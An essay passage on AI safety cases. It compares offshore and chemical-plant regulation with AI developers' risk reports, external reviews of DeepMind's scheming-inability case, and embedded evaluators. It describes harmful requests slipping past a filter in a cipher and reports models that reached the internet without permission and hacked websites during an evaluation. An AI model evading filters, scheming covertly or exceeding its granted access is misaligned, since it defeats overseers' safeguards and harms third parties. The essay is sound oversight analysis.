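People who worked with offshore safety cases were still complaining about them after 2006, which suggests that frequent resubmission was not the main reason the documents were empty. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations*, collected evidence for HSE on the 2015 rules that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. At one workshop, a participant said that safety cases had become 1,000-page documents. Others complained of duplication, and a workers' safety representative called the safety case "almost impenetrable" because of its size and complexity.

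Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, describe a growing perception that safety cases had once challenged how companies designed and ran installations, but had since become a matter of ticking boxes. They blame the growth of the rules and the demands of specialist readers:

- The number of regulations rose from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015.
- A safety case has to be self-contained, so it must include everything a reader needs to check compliance.
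- The regulator's specialists in subjects such as diving, wells and corrosion have 19 templates and guides between them, and each specialist wants a different kind of detail.
- Some of the required information, for instance on lighting and washbasins, has little to do with major accidents.

Thompson and Taylor are consultants, and they give their professional opinion without a sample of safety cases to support it. The documents might have become even worse if operators had still been resubmitting them every three years. But the offshore experience is good evidence that a slow schedule does not prevent safety cases from becoming paperwork.

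The 2015 rules required each company to write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. According to Burger, operators at first saw it as an administrative exercise that collected information they already held. Nobody knew how much detail it needed, so some policies ran to four pages and others to more than 20.

### Writing the whole document again

The 2015 rules also forced operators to update and re-issue the safety cases of 320 installations between July 2015 and July 2018. Inspectors told Burger that they had to read and assess the whole document when operators had not marked their changes. Some operators rewrote the entire safety case, which required a complete reassessment.

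These inspectors spent time on unchanged text that they could have spent on the changes. This cost grows with the number of documents, even if the system changes no faster. Suppose that checking everything that changes in a year takes reviewers *C* weeks, however many releases the changes are spread over, and that reading each document takes another *R* weeks. With *n* releases a year, the total is:

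$$W = C + nR$$

The table uses invented figures for a team that works 48 weeks a year. Checking the changes takes 24 weeks. Reading a whole document takes two weeks, or half a week if the writers have marked what is new.

| Releases a year | Work if reviewers read every document in full | Work if writers mark the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 12 | 48 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 24 | 72 weeks | 36 weeks |

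With 24 releases, the team that rereads everything is 24 weeks short, while the other has 12 weeks to spare. On these assumptions, frequent release does damage only because each document takes a fixed amount of work, which a developer can reduce without slowing its releases. The assumptions favor frequent release, because some tests have to be repeated in full on every new model, however small the change. Reviewers who read only marked passages can also miss an unmarked claim that is no longer true, like the one about networks that writers copied from version 1.

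Starting again also had some benefits. Owners of drilling rigs and other non-production installations told Burger that the new rules had renewed attention to safety cases and reduced complacency. They had just gone through a single large re-issue, which may do more to renew attention than the tenth in a series would.

### A date set in advance

A deadline can apply to submitting a safety case or to approving it. Britain's three-yearly rule was a submission deadline, while an AI developer that has announced a launch has in effect set an approval deadline. A late safety case is a nuisance under either kind of deadline, but an unfavourable one threatens only the launch.

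The offshore transition combined both kinds of date, because installations already operating needed an accepted safety case under the new rules by July 2018. The European directive set the timetable, so HSE could not change it. Rig owners were given only a year, which they called unrealistic. They also reported too little guidance early on and inspectors who disagreed about how much detail to include. Burger found no sign that inspectors accepted weaker safety cases to meet the date, but did not set out to test for this. The best evidence that a date can do harm is the study of drugs approved just before holidays.

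A fast schedule can make a fixed date less harmful. If the next release is a month away, a team can move an unfinished feature into it, whereas missing an annual release delays the feature by a year. This advantage disappears if the company promises customers a particular model on a particular day.

### Small releases in software

The strongest argument that frequent release is safe comes from ordinary software. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed software teams for about a decade. It asks how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of releases cause a failure that needs fixing, and how quickly they recover. Its reports have usually found that teams that release more often and get changes to users faster also have lower failure rates and recover sooner.

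DORA's 2024 report sorted teams into four groups:

| Group | How often teams release | Share of releases that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | On demand, often several times a day | 5% |
| High | Between daily and weekly | 20% |
| Medium | Between weekly and monthly | 10% |
| Low | Between monthly and every six months | 40% |

The fastest teams had the lowest failure rate and the slowest had the highest. But among the teams in between, those that released at least weekly had twice the failure rate of those that released less often.

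The usual explanation is the size of each change. A small change is easier to understand and test, and when something breaks, the team knows where to look. The 2024 report also found that teams using more AI had less stable releases, and its researchers suspected that AI tools led people to put more code into each release. In the 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was still associated with less stability, but also with faster delivery. That edition replaced the four groups with seven types of team, one of which worked slowly and had stable systems.

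These surveys are limited evidence about safety cases because respondents report their own failure rates and choose whether to take part. Good automatic tests may cause both frequent releases and few failures, in which case a team without such tests would gain nothing from releasing more often. DORA also formed its four groups from the same answers that the table compares, so the groups describe patterns among teams and do not measure the effect of speeding up.

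A low failure rate per release can also come with more failures in total. A team that releases once a day and fails 5% of the time has about 18 failures a year, while one that releases monthly and fails 40% of the time has about five. For a website the 18 may be preferable, because each is small and a team can undo it within the hour. For a system where a single failure could be catastrophic, the yearly total matters more, unless small changes make catastrophic failures rarer. DORA's figures cannot show whether they do, because they count failures that somebody noticed and fixed.

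The argument from small changes is also weaker for AI models. A programmer who alters one function can often show which parts of the program the change affects, but further training can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, so a developer cannot assume that a short training run made a small change.

Many small changes can also add up without any one of them prompting a full review. The offshore rules guard against this. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, guidance on the 2015 regulations, an operator must check at least every five years that the safety case is still fundamentally sound, and a material change in the meantime does not restart the five-year period. An AI developer could adopt the same rule with a shorter interval. This would bring back some scheduled reviews, but only to examine the changes accumulated since the last one.

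### Refusals and who pays for them

A long run of approvals could make reviewers stop expecting to refuse. It could also be a sign that the review process has stopped working. In the first section's invented example, a working process would approve about 94% of systems from a very careful developer, so it would have only about a 5% chance of approving 50 in a row. A developer that releases a model every four weeks would reach 50 approvals in just under four years, while an operator resubmitting every three years would need about 150 years. Frequent release therefore makes it possible to detect a failing process much sooner, provided that outsiders can see the refusals as well as the approvals.

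A rising approval rate, as in the offshore figures, is hard to interpret. HSE saw a benefit in operators now notifying it of designs early, which makes it more likely to accept the safety case the first time. HSE's early comments may well lead to safer designs, but first-time acceptances would also rise if inspectors became more lenient.

How readily a reviewer refuses probably depends on who loses by the refusal. It is an offence to run a British offshore installation without an accepted safety case, so refusing a three-yearly update could in principle have shut down a working platform. CMS explains that under the reform, a rejected revision leaves the existing safety case in force. The operator loses only the proposed change, which should make refusal easier. HSE charges operators for its assessments, about £8,100 per installation during the 2015–2018 transition, so it does not depend on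 sales from the platforms it approves.

An AI developer that refuses its own model loses the sales itself, although a fast schedule makes the loss smaller, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

When the government proposed to replace the regulator's approval of new equipment with independent verification, British tram and light rail operators raised a similar worry about who pays. They feared that the companies building a line would be under commercial pressure to hand it over with safety risks unresolved. The Department for Transport reported that the operators later accepted the principle of independent verification for work under their own direct control. Their objection is informed opinion, and neither they nor the Department measured whether builders' checks were weaker.

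### What the evidence singles out

Lack of review time has the strongest support, from the evidence on patent examiners and, in theory, from the queue calculation. A fixed approval date has the next strongest. Rewriting the whole document clearly takes up review time, but nobody has shown that it leads reviewers to miss faults in safety cases. It is only plausible that a record without refusals does damage, or that making the developer pay for refusals does. None of the evidence shows that frequent re-issue does harm when reviewers have enough time and can refuse approval.

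| Feature | How it would cause decay | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little review time for the interval | Reviewers skip the checks that take longest | Patent examiners granted more and poorer patents when they had less time | Good for patents, indirect for safety cases |
| Approval date fixed in advance | Teams resolve doubts in favour of the date | Drugs approved just before holidays had more adverse effects | Moderate |
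| Size of each change | Small changes never seem to justify repeating a test | DORA's surveys mostly favour small, frequent releases | Weak, and mostly against the thesis |
| Rewriting the whole document | Reviewers spend their time on unchanged text | Inspectors' accounts in Burger | Direct but anecdotal on the extra work, none on missed faults |
| Record with no refusals | Reviewers stop expecting to find a serious fault | People searching pictures missed more targets when targets were rare | Weak for safety cases |
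| Developer pays for a refusal | Reviewers and managers avoid an expensive answer | Light rail operators' fears about builders | Plausible only |
| Frequency alone | More documents reach the same reviewers | Offshore safety cases kept growing after three-yearly resubmission ended | Weak, and partly against the thesis |

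## Updating only what has changed

Inspectors who reread whole safety cases spend time on text that nobody has changed. A partial update, which revises only the parts of a safety case that a change affects, would save them that time. But because most of the old text stays in place, a careless partial update looks just like the copied claim about networks. To avoid this, the writers need to record what each claim depends on and give a reason for every claim they leave unchanged.

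### The steps, and an example

1. When writing the first full safety case, the team records the evidence for each claim and everything that evidence depends on, such as the model version or the staff on duty.
2. Before a re-issue, the team lists every difference between the old system and the new one, including differences in how people use it.
3. It marks each claim whose evidence depends on something in the list, and any claim that relies on a marked one.
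4. It gathers new evidence for the marked claims and argues them again.
5. For every other claim, it writes down why the old evidence still applies.

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot with a filter, a separate program that reads each request and blocks any that seeks help with making a chemical weapon. The developer replaces the chatbot's model with a more capable one and leaves the filter exactly as it was. The safety case has four claims:

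| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even without the filter, the model gives little help with weapons | Chemists' grades for its answers | The model | Test again |
| The filter blocks 99% of harmful requests | A trial on 1,000 stored requests | The filter, and the kinds of request the model can understand | Test again with new kinds of request |
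| Every request goes through the filter | A check of the server settings | The server settings | Stands if the settings are identical |
| Staff suspend an abusive account within an hour | A timed drill | Staffing and the account system | Stands if neither has changed |

A hurried team would probably leave the second claim alone, because the filter is the same. But suppose that 20 of every 1,000 harmful requests arrive in a cipher that the filter cannot read. The old model could not read it either, so those requests did no harm, and the team left them out of its trial. The filter missed about 10 of the other 980. The new model can read the cipher, so about 30 harmful requests now get an answer. If attackers noticed and half of their requests were in cipher, the number would be about 505. Throughout, the filter would go on blocking 99% of the stored requests in the original trial. (All these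 figures are invented.)

The team would catch this only if someone had written "the kinds of request the model can understand" in the third column. Most people would have written "the filter", because nothing went wrong while both programs had the same blind spot. A partial update therefore leaves out any dependency that the first analysis missed.

### Modules, indicators and expiry conditions

A modular safety case divides the argument into modules with fixed boundaries. For each module, the writers state what other modules can rely on it for and what it assumes about them. In the example, the filter's module would assume that the model understands only a given list of languages and codes. If a model understood more, this assumption would be false, and the writers would have to reopen the module even though nobody had changed the filter.

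Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases for frontier AI, and criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" covering an early stage of training. They argue that the stages of development affect one another and that a safety case is valuable for assessing the system as a whole. The cipher is an example of such an interaction, since neither the model nor the filter is faulty by itself. Modules help only when their writers have thought of the interaction and listed it as an assumption.

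Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases in 2015, using an example from aviation. The people responsible for a system would identify the assumptions that matter most, monitor them while the system runs, analyse what the data mean for the argument, and change the system or the safety case in response. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI, proposing partly automated software that links claims to current data and helps developers revise the argument when the data change.

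Cârlan and colleagues borrowed their measurements from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that recommends "safety performance indicators". Each indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Staff could send the filter 500 known harmful requests a week and count how many it misses. A filter that blocks 99% would miss five on average. If more than five misses set off an alarm, it would sound in about 38% of weeks by chance, and staff would soon ignore it. If it took more than ten misses to set off the alarm, a false alarm would come about once in 75 weeks, and a filter that had slipped to 97% would still set it off in about 88% of weeks. But an indicator measures only what its designers thought of, so if all 500 requests were in plain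 English, the count wouldn't measure how well the filter handles the cipher.

Writers can also attach an expiry condition to a claim, such as a date, an event or an amount of change after which the claim lapses. OpenAI does a version of this by recording the conditions under which a justification might fail. Anthropic came close to it in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic applied this assessment to future models within a specified scope. A model outside that scope would need a new argument, even if the people preparing its release thought it was similar to the models covered.

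None of these methods appears to have had a published trial at an AI developer. Denney and his colleagues described a proposal, and Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated theirs on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The demonstration shows that developers could link claims to data, but not that a team with a launch date would act on data that contradicted a claim. Cârlan and colleagues also caution that getting the initial argument right remains particularly important for the most severe risks. Buhl and colleagues said research was still needed on when and how to update safety cases after deployment, and nobody seems to have compared partial updates with full rewrites since then.

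### Taking the full argument out of the release

A developer can also write its main safety argument on a separate schedule, as Anthropic does, so that no launch waits for it. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months, but the company relaxed this rule in October 2024. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the short interval had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its latest round at the time had finished three days late, and that the delay had improved the evaluations by giving staff longer to draw out what the model could do.

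This is the most direct evidence from an AI developer that a short interval lowers the quality of safety work. But the company was explaining why it loosened its own rule, and more staff might have solved the same problem.

The 2024 rule required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or after six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with periodic risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, confirms that the interval was three to six months from the start. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic publishes three kinds of document:

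- **Every three to six months:** a risk report on all its publicly available models, and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.
- **With each release:** a system card, but no risk report.
- **Between reports:** an analysis of a single model, in either of two situations. The first is that Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is that it concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

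Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. In each risk report, it has to discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous report and look back at decisions to start using certain new models internally. Anthropic therefore has a regular occasion to list what has changed, which is the second step of a partial update.

Since July, Anthropic's risk reports have described the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be more thorough than its system cards and expected this to be easier if writers did not have to add recent changes at short notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has a coverage date of 15 July, so it did not have to cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released between those dates.

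Anthropic's August report, the second under the new policy, compares well with copied safety text. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of periodic reports at first. He found almost all of the 186 pages meaningfully new, and thought Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. But he disagreed with much of the reasoning, and two reports are too few to predict what later ones will be like.

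The schedule protects the risk report from launch-date pressure, but it also lets Anthropic release a model based on an argument written months earlier. The analysis required between reports is meant to cover this gap. It depends on Anthropic judging what counts as significantly more capable, which can be difficult even with plenty of data. The August report covers an internal model, Model 2, that was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, a lead Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

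Outsiders can also judge the same models differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced on the day METR published the review that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy.

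### Small changes that add up

As with offshore safety cases, small changes can add up without any one of them prompting a full review. Suppose a team's tests can reliably detect an improvement in a dangerous ability only if it exceeds 10%. Five models in a row could each be 9% better than the one before and still pass as no more dangerous. The fifth would be 54% better than the model in the last full analysis.

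The remedy is to compare each new model with the last one that had a full analysis. By the second release, the improvement would be about 19%, which the test would detect. A limit on total change works similarly. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the first three releases would stay under a fourfold limit, and the fourth would exceed it with a total increase of about five times.

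Anthropic's current trigger for an analysis between reports is weaker in this respect. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. Each release can therefore raise the baseline for the next, so a series of modest improvements might never require a separate analysis. The six-month limit on risk reports keeps this from going on indefinitely, but at the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases in 2026, about three models could come out in that time.

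### Safeguards that nobody reopens

If writers reopen only what has changed, a fault in an unchanged part can last for years. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the report, describes a possible example. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that guard against misuse. It then raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A gap that long must have begun before the February risk report, so Anthropic wrote a full report without finding it.

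Mowshowitz also describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. In both examples, people seem to have relied on a safeguard without checking that it still worked.

A team can guard against this by rechecking a few unchanged claims at every release. If a safety case has 12 unchanged claims and the team rechecks three each time, it checks them all in four releases, or about seven and a half months at the Opus pace. The team should choose claims by a fixed rota or at random, because people who pick for themselves may avoid the claims that take longest to check. For anything staff can measure, the indicators described earlier provide a continuous check.

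### When one change affects every claim

The objection most specific to AI is that further training can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, so developers often cannot tell which claims the training affects. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that an AI model's abilities emerge from training on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and that developers discover them afterwards. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own argument that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

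Claims about a model also depend on one another. Anthropic divides its August argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, which should make it easier to update in part. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without leaving signs in their reasoning or actions. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's account, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. If a new model cast doubt on the first claim, the team would have to rework most of the argument.

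The safe response is to mark every claim about the model's behaviour for rechecking whenever anyone trains the model further. A partial update then saves work only on other claims, such as those about server settings, security and staff procedures. In the chatbot example, two of the four claims would still stand. A developer can save more work by arguing that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, but *A Structured Approach* warns that "no worse than baseline" arguments are weaker when nobody formally certified the baseline.

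### When to start again

Chemical plants face the same problem. Since 1992, American safety rules have required companies that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to assess every change to a process before making it, unless they are replacing a part with an equivalent. A team must also update and revalidate the whole hazard analysis at least every five years.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, distinguishes an "update" of the old analysis from a "redo", in which the team works through the hazards again from the beginning. Under its guidance, companies choose between the two after assessing the quality of the earlier analysis and what has happened at the plant since. The usual reasons for a redo are that the earlier team missed hazards or kept poor records, that too many changes have built up, or that an accident has shown the analysis to be wrong.

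The law sets the five-year limit but leaves this choice to the company. A company that is short of time can therefore choose an update when it needs a redo, just as an AI developer could. To prevent that, a developer could publish its conditions for a redo in advance. For example, it could promise to start again in any of these situations:

- The new model exceeds the last fully analysed one by a set margin on any test of a dangerous ability.
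- An incident or an indicator has shown that a claim was false.
- The developer has changed the standard that the claims have to meet.
- A year has passed since the last full analysis.

The third condition guards against shifting standards, like NASA's for the Shuttle's engines. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and novel biological weapons between its first two risk reports, and explained the changes in the second. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a team listed only changes to the model, it could keep the sentence "the model is below the threshold" without noticing that the threshold had changed.

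Under these conditions, a developer would still write a full safety case for any model that is a large step forward. Mowshowitz judged the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview to be worth several release cycles, and a gain that large would almost certainly exceed any sensible margin. Partial updates would suit releases like Sonnet 5, which performed close to a model already on sale, provided the developer ran new tests of their behaviour.

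## Reviews that can come out against release

Partial updates save a team time, but this helps little unless reviewers use that time to look for reasons against release. They need a way to record their doubts, a check on whether they notice real faults, and enough independence to report those faults.

### Keeping a list of doubts

Eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, measures confidence in a claim by how many doubts about it the writers have removed. It sorts these doubts, called defeaters, by whether they concern the claim, the evidence, or the link between the two, as the engineers at QNX did.

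Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 sets a stricter finishing line, which is that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. If the writers cannot remove a doubt, they have to assess the risk it leaves, and someone has to accept that risk openly. For the chatbot filter that supposedly blocks 99% of harmful requests, the record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Doubt | Kind | What the team did | Status |
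|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers may write in a cipher that the filter cannot read | Claim false | Tried 200 requests in cipher, and the filter missed 190 | Confirmed |
| The filter's makers may have trained it on the stored requests | Evidence unsound | Compared the two sets and found no overlap | Removed |
| Attackers may spread one request over a long conversation | Evidence does not support the claim | Nothing yet | Open |
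| Attackers may invent a new code after release | Claim false | Set up weekly checks, and the head of safety accepted the remaining risk | Accepted |

If the developer's rule is to release no model while a doubt is confirmed or open, the doubts in two rows of this table block the release. A reader of the ordinary safety case would see only the 99% and would have to think of the cipher on their own.

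The list also helps at the next re-issue, because the writers can see which answers depended on the old model. But a hurried writer can copy the word "Removed" as easily as the sentence about networks. Counting removed doubts can also mislead, because a team can raise many easy ones. Removing 19 of 20 doubts looks reassuring even if the remaining one is about the cipher.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

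In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case concluding that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not want. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

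Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument from outside the company. They deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe, as Leveson recommends, and worked in six steps:

1. They studied how to write and check safety cases.
2. Each member read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts.
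3. The team examined the purpose, scope and logic of the case.
4. They modelled the system and worked out four ways in which it could cause severe harm.
5. They weighed the evidence and searched for counterexamples.
6. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or meant it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they supplied a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, with its 185,000 employees. DeepMind also claimed in its diagram that the model could not cause any severe harm, but in the text it mostly limited the claim to harm through scheming.

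The most serious finding concerned the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, which the rest of the argument relied on. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They cited two accidents against the premise, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

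CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they count more against the broad claim in the diagram than against the narrower one about scheming. A defender could reply that a model trying to cause harm would still have to hide its intentions from the people watching it.

The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on the tested tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it would lack it in real use. Two of them had tried weighing each piece of evidence by how much more likely it was if the claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable but the resulting numbers unhelpful, because the probabilities were subjective and the tests overlapped.

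The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and they had little contact with DeepMind. That covered a single round of criticism. DeepMind had expected the safety case's conclusion to hold for immediate successors released within four months. The review came out nearly a year after the safety case, so it could not have affected the release.

According to Barrett and colleagues, many of the problems they later worked out in detail were already among the doubts from their first reading, once they had combined everyone's notes. More experienced members spotted more of them. With closer contact, the team could have rejected the case at that point and asked for the missing information. This suggests that much of the review's value came from the reviewers' expertise. The study had no comparison team reading the paper without Assurance 2.0, and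 one of the reviewers, Bloomfield, was also one of the method's inventors.

### Planting flaws to measure a review

An outside review doesn't show what the reviewers missed. Airports have a way to measure what luggage screeners miss. Threat image projection software inserts an artificial gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that the item was artificial. Supervisors can count how many of these items each screener catches. Screeners also see threats more often, which might keep them from missing rare ones.

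A developer could do the same with safety cases. A coordinator outside the review team would alter some drafts, for example by deleting a hazard, citing a test of an older model, or changing a result in the test log while leaving the summary alone. Reviewers would know that some drafts contained planted flaws but not which ones. After they gave their verdict, and before anyone decided on the release, the coordinator would reveal and remove the flaws.

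This measures the bottom line of the likelihood ratio, which in the first section's invented example was 20% for the working process and 95% for the paperwork process. Suppose a coordinator plants a serious flaw in three safety cases over a year, and that each process misses planted flaws at the same rate as real ones. The chance that it approves all three is:

- working process: 0.20³, or about 0.8%
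- paperwork process: 0.95³, or about 86%

Three approvals would be about 107 times more likely under the paperwork process. An outsider counting ordinary approvals would need to see about 50 releases before a perfect record became suspicious.

Measuring the catch rate precisely takes many more planted flaws. If reviewers catch five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Software engineers also use planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch six of ten planted flaws and three real ones, there were probably about five real flaws in total, so about two remain. This estimate assumes planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones.

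The assumption is doubtful, because a coordinator can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of. Flaws that reviewers missed, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, would be a better source. Planted flaws also take up reviewers' time. A reviewer who finds a real flaw may assume it is a plant and drop it, so the coordinator has to say quickly whether it is one.

Planting errors in a safety document shows whether reviewers catch them, but it doesn't check the tests the document relies on. To check those tests, a developer could train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether its safety team notices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it recently worked with METR to stress-test the systems that monitor its models for misbehaviour. No AI developer appears to have published results from planting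 errors in its safety documents.

### Who chooses the reviewer

An experiment published in 2013 tested independent checking of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required many factories to have an auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.

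Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new one, they reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because factories were assigned to the new system at random, the difference was probably due to the system. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. Pollution also has a true value that a second technician can measure, while two careful experts can disagree about whether an AI model is safe enough.

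Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied audits of working conditions in factories that supply global companies. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had visited the same factory before, and when the factory was paying for the audit. The auditors were not assigned at random, so other explanations are harder to rule out. The study still raises the concern that a long relationship may make a reviewer more lenient, even though familiarity helps the reviewer notice changes.

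### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers of AI systems have usually seen only what the developer chose to show them. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase "employee-like access".

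Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff have office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic has encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR can also say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report.

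OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them have described their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
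| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Most internal tools, but not customer data, legal advice or, as a rule, model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, safety case documents |
| Choice of people | Employees encouraged to talk to METR | OpenAI approves which employees Apollo may interview | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
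| Publication | No veto, with redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the review would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this resembled contract work.

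Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the programme fell short of the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

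Anthropic's record also shows the limits of access. Before the embedded team started, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of what persuaded it.

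METR published its criticism in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the reviewers reported that it had made no redactions and that they had not changed any conclusions. The newer terms will matter more if Anthropic dislikes a future review.

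None of these arrangements copies Gujarat's random assignment or central fund, since each developer picks its own evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce has refused payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. The published terms deal with access and publication but do not appear to let any evaluator stop a release, so an unfavourable finding would have to influence the release through publicity or the developer's own managers.

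### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

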